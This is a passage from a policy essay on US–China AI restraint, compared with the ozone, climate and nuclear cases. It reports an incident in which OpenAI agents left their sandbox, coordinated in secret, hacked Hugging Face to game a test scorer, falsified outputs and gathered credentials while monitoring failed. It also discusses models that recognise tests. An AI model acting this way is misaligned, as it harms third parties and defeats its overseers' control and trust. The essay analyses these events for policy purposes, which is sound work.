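| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. In the 140–160 version, every group suffered it.

The sharp drop between these two versions follows from the value of a single chip. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. When the group needs exactly 150 chips and has 150, a player who holds one back saves €0.95 and loses €15, so nobody has a reason to cheat. When the target could be any of the values between 145 and 155, holding back one chip raises the risk of the loss by about 10 percentage points, which costs €1.50 on average. Cheating still doesn't pay. Between 140 and 160, the same chip changes the risk by only 5 points, worth €0.75, and now it does pay. Each player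 can reason in this way, and the group falls short. In general, cooperation is stable only if

width of the range ≤ loss ÷ net cost of a chip

which here is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

Players still have an incentive to contribute when they are unsure only about the size of the loss. Suppose they know they need 150 chips, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. Holding back the last chip needed still costs €15 on average, and at least €10. In an earlier experiment, published in 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the threshold destroyed cooperation, while uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference to it.

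Vague warnings are still better than none. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), groups with no threshold bought 49 chips on average, and groups with a threshold between 100 and 200 bought 77. Both averages were well below what safety required. The two 2014 papers give matching results for the version with a threshold of 150 and the version with a threshold between 100 and 200, so they probably draw on the same groups and should not count as independent confirmation.

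In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether better scientific information could improve cooperation halfway through a ten-round game. Forty groups of six contributed money towards a target to avoid a loss. Three-quarters of the groups knew at first only that the target lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of these groups received a vague warning that it lay between $84 and $156, and others received a precise warning that it lay between $108 and $132. Measured against a target of $120, 30% of groups with no warning would have avoided the loss, compared with 40% after the vague warning, 70% after the precise one, and 90% when the target was known from the start. With only ten groups per version, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance, but the precise warning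 clearly raised contributions in the later rounds.

The participants are students playing for small sums, and ten equal players do not closely resemble two great powers. The game also adds up everyone's effort, whereas loss of control is closer to a weakest-link problem. Still, the reasoning about the value of contributing one more chip applies to AI. If nobody knows which system would be dangerous, two rival governments can each tell themselves that the next step is probably safe.

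As in the model of two rivals, a large enough loss can sustain cooperation despite great uncertainty about the threshold. If the loss in the game were €150, cooperation would be stable even if the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. But the players knew that a threshold existed and what range it lay in, while researchers agree on neither for AI.

### What researchers measure in AI

Much of the evidence on loss of control comes from tests in which researchers put a model in an artificial situation and record whether it deceives people, evades oversight or copies itself without permission. Chinese researchers run such tests too. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, evaluated 18 models against "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which mark intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, but some models trained to reason at length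 crossed yellow lines on deception and self-replication. Researchers in China and elsewhere therefore have at least some measurements in common.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a catastrophic loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It came out in February, five months before the most serious incident so far.

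METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, puts more weight on what agents do during real work. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps without supervision at each one. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish, the work. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

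In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had meant them to work without internet access and mostly separately. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got online, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of servers there and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

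Nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to hack Hugging Face, and the company was slow to notice. The agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages since 12 May, and one internal team saw some of this activity later that month. The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring issued an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

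METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated how the agents had behaved. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. He and his colleagues found few signs that the agents were trying to deceive humans.

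Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI for this investigation, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the full report's opening. They looked almost entirely at 7–13 July and did not examine how far the breach extended or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. On those questions, outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account, although the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

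OpenAI can partly explain the agents' behavior. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. During an earlier training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents had increasingly probed off-limits systems, and the training had rewarded some of this probing. OpenAI found the pattern afterwards, using monitors it had improved with hindsight.

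Other cases suggest this was not an isolated event. Anthropic, OpenAI's main American competitor, has disclosed similar incidents, and METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### When models recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently in a test, unlike chlorine monoxide, which behaves the same when an aircraft flies through it to take a reading. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The best model did much better than chance, though not quite as well as people. The International AI Safety Report found that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

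A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test, so a good result offers little reassurance about real use. Bad behaviour is also hard to interpret, since a model may treat an obviously artificial scenario like a game. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour in its June assessment.

In July, agents' awareness of the test contributed to real harm. Many agents already had the answers they needed, but they had read online about a stricter version of the scorer and expected it to reject those answers as cheating. This was partly why they kept attacking Hugging Face. The scorer OpenAI was using did not check for this, so the agents gained nothing by continuing. Greenblatt adds that more than 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications he saw were crude trials and easy to spot, but a more capable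 system might produce more convincing ones.

### The missing relation between AI development and catastrophe

A tonne of CFC-11 has a known effect on ozone, and a tonne of carbon dioxide has a roughly known effect on temperature. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. If a company doubles the compute it uses to train a model, governments have no accepted method for estimating whether the probability of catastrophe rises, or by how much.

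Lawmakers have used training compute as a stand-in for risk. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This is a practical way to pick out the largest models, but nobody derived the number from measurements of harm. The Hugging Face breach shows how imprecise this measure can be. OpenAI describes the internal model that drove the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part but accounted for only about 5% of the activity, by the investigators' estimate. The two models may not have run equally often, but differences in training probably mattered more than size.

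The internal model was also a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. If the United States and China exchange methods for testing models before release, as Bessent expected in November, those tests could miss systems like this one.

Governments have no agreed way to calculate the risk from AI, so they have to rely on expert judgement, and experts disagree widely. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", a person with an unusually good record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and hardly changed their estimates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% for extinction or a similarly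 permanent loss of human power. These figures predate the 2026 incidents, and some of the forecasters would probably answer differently now, but a government can still find a respectable expert to support almost any policy.

The American and Chinese governments have not agreed on what would count as the threat. The Center for American Progress reports that shortly before the September talks, China's state broadcaster CCTV published a post calling for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". American officials had been discussing how to persuade China to restrict AI models with dangerous capabilities, and CCTV asked why the United States did not investigate its own companies first. No government had to ask whether scientists' announcement of a hole in the ozone layer was a move in a trade dispute.

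### Montreal came before proof

Advocates of an AI agreement can point out that governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 while the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute, and only a few years after official forecasts of global ozone loss had fallen sharply. If governments could act under that much doubt, it seems unreasonable to demand certainty about AI.

Nobody should expect proof of a catastrophe before it happens, and a treaty can start small. The 1987 Montreal Protocol only required countries to halve their CFC use. In 1990, after the science had become much firmer, the parties agreed to phase CFCs out completely.

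The doubt about ozone loss in 1987 was narrower than the doubt about AI. Negotiators had set the Antarctic ozone hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. They relied on the chemistry of 1974, which researchers had spent thirteen years testing, and argued mainly about how large the global loss would be. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments distinguish doubt about the size of a loss from doubt about a threshold, and the doubt in 1987 was closer to the first kind. Everyone accepted that more CFCs meant less ozone. Restraint also cost the United States so little that it did not need strong evidence. An advocate who draws on the Montreal Protocol therefore needs to show either that restraint on AI would be similarly cheap or that the evidence is stronger than it was for CFCs.

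### Whether the 2026 incidents settle the matter

Others think recent events have made the argument about proof outdated. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, called the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence we have so far" of what losing control might look like. OpenAI itself calls it a "warning shot". The Center for American Progress, which quotes Toner, wanted American officials to give their Chinese counterparts a technical briefing on the attack.

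AI agents have acted against their developers' intentions, worked together without permission and harmed third parties, so it is no longer reasonable to call the possibility speculative. The people responsible did not stop the July attack for about eleven days because they did not know about it.

The catastrophe itself, however, is still a forecast. OpenAI shut the agents down once it understood what was happening. They had broken into Hugging Face mainly to cheat on a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI attributes their actions to attempts to complete evaluations. Some agents came closest to the feared scenario when they abandoned their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Researchers who worry about loss of control have long predicted that capable systems would seek power as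 a means to other ends. They and the sceptics disagree about whether a few days of this behaviour in July foreshadows anything larger. The ozone hole over Antarctica, by contrast, was the predicted kind of damage, already under way across a continent.

An incident can also change both governments' estimates of the risk without bringing them closer together. The Center for American Progress suspects that Chinese leaders believe their own laboratories are under control and that the main danger is an American company rushing out a new model. If so, the breach may have convinced Beijing that the United States needs restraint. Xiao also warns that when trust is low, a government hit by a malfunctioning AI system may mistake the malfunction for a deliberate attack and retaliate, in which case visible harm would make cooperation harder.

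Several prominent researchers doubt the catastrophic scenario. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that large language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology" that will spread gradually and that people can control with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. They also reject using extinction probabilities in policy, because there are no comparable past events or accepted theory on which to base them.

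The July breach provides evidence for both sides of the debate over whether familiar safety methods are enough for AI. A leading company's ordinary safeguards failed for days, but ordinary security monitoring then caught the agents, and OpenAI has since tightened its controls, as an airline would after a crash. To judge whether the failure or the response matters more, researchers would need a consistent record of such incidents over several years, including how long each lasted and what ended it. Farman's team could recognise the ozone loss because the survey had taken the same reading at Halley for almost three decades. For AI, reporting to the existing public databases is voluntary, and companies usually leave out the details that would reveal an incident's cause. After the breach, METR asked companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst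 of them, The Decoder reports.

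## How much power the restricted activity brings

The strategic value of a restricted activity is the military, economic or political advantage a state gains over its rivals by pursuing it. In the model of two rivals, this value corresponds to r, the amount a state loses to its rival if it restrains itself and the rival does not.

This is different from the ordinary cost of restraint, c. If a ban on CFCs adds $20 to the price of a refrigerator, buyers are worse off, but no foreign army becomes stronger. A ban with the same total cost that delays a new fighter aircraft by five years could give a rival a military advantage if the rival doesn't stop too. To rank the cases, we therefore need to know both how much money was at stake and what a rival could have done with its advantage if only one side had stopped.

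### What restraint meant in the earlier cases

CFCs brought very little power. American producers sold roughly $750 million worth a year in the mid-1980s, and DuPont got about 2% of its revenue from them. The industry's lobby group estimated that CFCs went into American goods and services worth $28 billion a year, or about 0.6% of GDP, mostly refrigeration, air conditioning and foam. The armed forces also used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and related chemicals called halons to put out fires in tanks and aircraft. But the Soviet Union could not have gained much of an edge over the United States by making more of either.

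With infectious disease, restraint means reporting an outbreak and accepting that other countries may stop flights and refuse the reporting country's goods. India lost an estimated $2 billion in trade and tourism after plague broke out in Surat in 1994. When South African scientists announced the omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. These losses give a government a strong motive to delay reporting, but they give a rival hardly any usable power. Between the United States and China, embarrassment may matter more than money, since each blamed the other for the pandemic in 2020.

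Fossil fuels are worth far more. They supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and China gets more than half of its energy from coal. The world burns about 100 million barrels of oil a day, which costs around $2.5 trillion a year at $70 a barrel. Warships and aircraft run on oil, and exporters can put pressure on importers. In his APEC speech in November, Trump promoted American energy exports and said US oil companies were "moving in" to Venezuela (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

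Climate targets take effect slowly, however. A country that cuts its emissions by 2% a year may end up somewhat poorer than a rival that does not, but it can still defend itself. Governments have also protected military emissions from these targets. At Kyoto in 1997, American negotiators obtained an exemption for fuel burned in multilateral military operations.

### Germs as weapons

Pathogen research is a harder case within health, because the same laboratory skills can produce vaccines and weapons. The International Health Regulations do not restrict such research. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans making germs and toxins for hostile use but allows work on them for protection.

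The two superpowers valued biological weapons differently. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and they worried that American research would show weaker states how to build a cheap deterrent. The Soviet Union later signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the military cause only in 1992.

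The United States gave up weapons it thought it could do without, while the Soviet Union kept weapons it thought were useful. This fits the idea that restraint depends on strategic value. But the convention has no inspectors, so it is hard to say how much of the Soviet cheating was due to the value of the weapons and how much to the low risk of getting caught.

### When relative gains matter

Relative gains are what a state gains compared with a rival. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states often turn down agreements that would benefit them because a partner would benefit more. He put the idea in a formula:

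U = V − k(W − V)

Suppose a state values an agreement at its own gain minus k times any gap in its partner's favour, where k is how much the state minds that gap. If an agreement is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China, the gap is 2. If k is 0, the United States values the agreement at 3 and signs. If k is 1, the value falls to 1. If k is 2, the value is −1, and the United States refuses an agreement that would have made it better off.

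Robert Powell, another political scientist, asked where k comes from. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), he modelled two states that first decide whether to cooperate and can later attack each other. A state that gains more in the first stage is more likely to win a war in the second. If the expected losses from war are low enough to make it a real option, states avoid agreements that favour the other side, since they might later have to fight a stronger opponent. If the losses would be too high for either side to consider war, states can cooperate even when one gains more. On this view, states' concern about relative gains varies with their circumstances and is greatest when a state can turn an advantage into force.

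Duncan Snidal added in the same year that relative gains matter less when there are many states of similar size, because a state that falls behind one partner may gain on several others. Relative gains matter more in AI, because the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else and each compares itself mainly with the other.

Researchers disagree about whether a lead in AI can be turned into military force. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions under which superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Progress would have to be sudden, since otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene in time. The system would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is too dangerous to attack. If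 AI never undermines deterrence, war between the two countries remains extremely destructive, and by Powell's reasoning neither should worry so much about a gap. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also challenges the assumption that winning the race would be decisive.

But governments act on what they expect, and even a smaller advantage would be attractive. For example, a state with better AI might break into its rival's networks more easily or plan operations faster.

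### How Washington values AI

American officials talk about AI as a source of power over rivals. According to Asia Times, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring "a race to achieve global dominance" and predicts economic and military benefits for whoever has the largest AI ecosystem. Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, as saying the United States had to win "to remain the leading economic and military power". Trump used his "whoever wins" line in September 2026, when he played down calls for his government to slow AI development, according to Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report.

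US export controls are better evidence of how much power the government expects AI to bring than politicians' talk of a race. Politicians call many things a race, but the United States gives up sales to enforce the controls. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim was to keep China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage".

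Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries' data centres. The rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or about twenty other places. It must add together linked data centres and count access through intermediaries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Developers train frontier systems on at least tens of thousands of such chips, so the rule also affects Chinese companies far from the frontier.

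The rule can also cover chips already in place. A foreign data centre needs authorisation if it later starts providing that much computing power to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers also need a licence to ship any of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company that meets reporting requirements.

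BIS said the chip rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue with China, therefore also runs one of the two bodies that directed the rule.

Officials will review licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. But the licence requirement depends on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters, so it applies to careful and reckless Chinese laboratories alike. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. The American government is fairly relaxed about these systems but concerned about general computing power, which could serve many purposes, including military ones. Kyoto's negotiators, by contrast, limited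 civilian emissions and exempted some military fuel.

A government can sell some chips to a rival and still think that chips decide the balance of power. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November 2026 he suggested the more powerful Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The sales show that commerce counts for something, but a seller who releases each product only after a better one exists is still trying to preserve a gap, which is a relative gain.

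Trump's position on regulation is a little more flexible than his slogans suggest. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. According to A News, he also said of international efforts to control it, "we won't allow that to happen". But CNA reports that he told Fox News he and Xi both want moderate safety regulation and would work on it together. These statements are compatible if he mainly objects to outside control. He might then accept shared testing methods but not a treaty that caps what American companies may build.

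### How Beijing values AI

China's government described AI as a focus of international competition years before the American Action Plan. Its 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and called for closer links between civilian and military AI work. In August 2025 it set targets for spreading AI through the economy, including adoption rates for AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

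These plans emphasise using AI in factories, services and government more than being the first to build superintelligence. If this is what Chinese leaders mainly want, they might lose less from a limit on the most extreme systems than US officials assume. But Chinese officials also want the country to be self-sufficient in the chips and models that these uses depend on, and they suspect that foreign proposals for restraint are meant to prevent that.

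Chinese officials and state media reacted with suspicion in September 2026 when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He also warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world and asked the United States to keep restricting chip sales. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for the AI sector. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, said the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like with a country that restricts China's access to compute.

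Amodei's proposal makes sense from an American point of view, because a country with a secure lead can afford to slow down. China has much less reason to agree, since it would be accepting second place. Chinese leaders do take some AI risks seriously, and the minister of state security has called for faster work on a system to manage them. But according to Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian article that draws partly on Bloomberg, Beijing treats regulation at home and international competition as separate matters and is still unwilling to accept outside limits on development.

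Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Guo's reason was that Chinese officials could see an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom they could talk to.

### Whether an uncontrollable AI is worth having

The most direct objection is that an AI nobody controls gives its owner no advantage. On this view, superintelligence has no real strategic value, and r is much smaller than the two governments think.

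Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the belief of racing's advocates that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. A rival that foresaw this would have reason to attack the project, sabotage it or steal the results. Progress fast enough to stay ahead of every other country would probably also be too fast for the developers' methods of control. If the developers did keep control, the few people in charge would hold enough power to overthrow the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

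Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. In their illustration, both get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice for a state that is only about 11% sure its rival will hold back, compared with 75% in the earlier example, where the threat was likely and restraint was burdensome. The threshold is so low because they assume winning the race is worth little.

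They also describe a situation in which a state would build superintelligence anyway. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of the system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers a Chinese system as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. It therefore builds the system, because 10% is less than 20%. If an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese system below 10%, holding back would be the better choice. So the argument still depends on trust, and on how bad each government thinks it would be to lose to the other.

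A state can approach superintelligence gradually, building a slightly better system each year, and each system is useful as long as people can control it. Suppose each new generation brings the state a benefit of 1 if it stays under control, but has a 1% chance of escaping control and causing a loss of 50. The expected gain from one more step is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, so the step looks worthwhile. After fifty such steps, the chance of having lost control is about 40%. An uncontrollable system is worth nothing to its owner, but the last controllable one may be worth more than any other, and nobody knows in advance which one that is.

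*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the same trade-off. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins without a disaster, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

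If a team cuts its safety slightly, it is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster when it does. When no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, these two effects balance at

s = µ / (e × n)

where n is the number of teams, and s cannot exceed 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams have half as much enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. Nobody in the model wants a disaster, yet teams that fear one another's success accept a large chance of one.

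One result is a problem for the case for openness. With two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and is also 67% if the teams learn each other's. A team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. However, this result is about knowing who is ahead, and knowing that a rival is keeping to an agreement would have a different effect.

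In this model, losing to a rival is at worst as bad as disaster, which is a harsh assumption if disaster means human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets disaster be much worse than losing. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1. The table uses the paper's formulas to show how bad losing control must be before pausing is the better choice for two evenly matched states.

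| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, little technical uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, more technical uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, little technical uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if the harm from losing control would be less than 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Pausing becomes easier if winning matters less, or if nobody is sure how much capability superintelligence requires.

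A gap between the two states makes the leader more willing to pause and the other less willing. Under the assumptions in the first row, a state that is far behind will pause alongside the leader only if the harm from losing control reaches about 4.2, because it has little chance of winning safely and so little to lose by gambling. If the model is right, chip controls that widen the American lead make the United States more willing to accept a mutual pause and China less willing.

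Roussel and colleagues think perceptions of the danger are moving in a favourable direction. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers, opinion polls, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

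Katzke and Futerman make a good case against a deliberate sprint for superintelligence, particularly if leaders believe control is likely to fail. But as they acknowledge, a state can pursue a general lead in technology without such a sprint. Most of what Washington has done so far, including the chip rule, serves that broader aim, and they do not show the lead is worthless. Their argument supports a narrow limit on the most extreme systems more than a limit on AI as a whole.

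### Nuclear arms control as a counterexample

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons, even though few things have more strategic value. In 1972 they froze the number of their long-range missile launchers and restricted defences against missiles. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all 2,692 of their ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Later treaties cut the number of long-range weapons, and satellites and inspectors checked compliance. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now.

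Low strategic value is therefore not strictly necessary for rivals to cooperate. But a few more nuclear weapons brought much less advantage than having any at all. By 1972 each superpower could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the other, so another thousand warheads would have cost a lot and changed little. The treaties left both sides with thousands of warheads. In the model's terms, r was small at the margin, even though neither side would have disarmed alone.

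The limit on missile defences is a stronger counterexample, because an effective shield could have been decisive. A country safe from retaliation could have threatened the other at will. The two governments largely gave up the option of building such a shield for thirty years, until the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. The limit was easier to accept because the defences of the time worked badly and an attacker could overwhelm them cheaply by building more missiles.

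The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on nuclear arms control in the early years, when either could still hope to gain an advantage. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and was already developing its own. The two countries did not agree to numerical limits on their arsenals until 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments. The crisis led sooner to two smaller steps, a direct line between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests, both in 1963.

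AI today looks more like nuclear weapons in 1946 than in 1972. One side is ahead, the other is trying to catch up, and nobody knows of a level of AI capability beyond which more would be pointless. China's nuclear record is also discouraging, because it has long refused to join talks on limiting arsenals. It argues that the American and Russian arsenals are many times larger than its own, which had about 600 warheads in 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

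Still, advocates of an AI agreement would do better to cite nuclear treaties than the Montreal Protocol, because the superpowers reached those treaties while competing for military advantage. The nuclear record supports more modest hopes, such as an emergency line at first, and caps only once neither side expects to win the race. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September resembles the 1963 direct line between Washington and Moscow.

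### Rivalry over clean energy

Another objection is that climate was never a low-stakes case. Chinese factories have more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of solar panel production and make about three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. The United States responded with subsidies for its own industry in 2022 and, in 2024, with tariffs of 100% on Chinese electric cars and 50% on solar cells. In October 2025, China responded to new American export restrictions with sweeping export controls on rare earths, which are used in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. Both countries later suspended these export restrictions as part of a trade truce.

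The climate case now involves substantial strategic competition over energy, but most of it concerns the products that replace fossil fuels. The competition that has made solar panels cheaper also tends to lower emissions, so each country can pursue an advantage and reduce the shared danger at once. With frontier AI, by contrast, the same system that brings the advantage might escape control.

Rivalry over clean energy has also done some damage to climate efforts. American tariffs keep out the cheapest solar panels and electric cars, which slows the replacement of fossil fuels, and politicians in Washington can present a climate policy as a gift to Chinese manufacturers.

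## Whether something else can replace the restricted activity

A substitute is a product or method that serves the same purpose as the restricted activity without its danger, and it need not resemble what it replaces. A pump spray contains no CFCs, but it gets deodorant onto skin, which is all most buyers of aerosol cans wanted. In the model of two rivals, a good substitute lowers c, the cost of restraint.

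To judge a substitute, we can ask whether it does the same job, how much more it costs, and who profits from it. Who profits matters because the makers of the old product usually know the most about alternatives and influence the rules. They resist a restriction less if they can sell the replacement.

### CFCs, use by use

CFCs were easy to replace in aerosols. When the United States banned them in most sprays in 1978, manufacturers could switch to pumps and other cheap alternatives. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, describes such changes as essentially free and requiring little research.

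Refrigeration was harder, because a refrigerant has to boil at the right temperature without burning, corroding the pipes or poisoning anyone. Chemists looked for molecules similar to CFCs but with less chlorine. CFC-12 has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does much less damage to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which has no chlorine.

In 1988, DuPont's main candidate to replace CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners was a related chemical, HFC-134a. The company expected safety tests to take at least five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. It had reason to be cautious, since a promising solvent for electronics had recently turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals.

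For some foams and solvents, replacements were already on sale. DuPont had introduced new blowing agents for foam food packaging and new cleaners for circuit boards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. But many electronics companies cleaned their boards with water-based solutions, or changed the manufacturing process so that the boards needed no cleaning, rather than wait for another DuPont chemical, according to Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*.

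DuPont expected the new chemicals to sell for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced. Most customers could bear this because CFCs made up so little of the cost of the final product. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs, paying ten times as much for the chemical adds $18, or less than 4%.

Some of these substitutes then needed replacing too. HCFCs still destroy some ozone, and the US Congress set limits on them in 1990, although DuPont had planned to use them to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand. HFCs don't destroy ozone, but the Stimson Center notes that they can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Governments agreed to cut them in 2016.

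Governments allowed exemptions where no replacement existed. Asthma inhalers, for example, could contain CFCs for years after the general ban. But users can also claim to have no alternative when they do. American farmers lobbied to keep methyl bromide, a poisonous gas for sterilising soil, although Jehn points out that they were using it on crops such as strawberries and could replace it fairly easily. Governments exempted uses where a ban would cause "significant market disruption", which delayed the phase-out by several years.

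### What changed DuPont's mind

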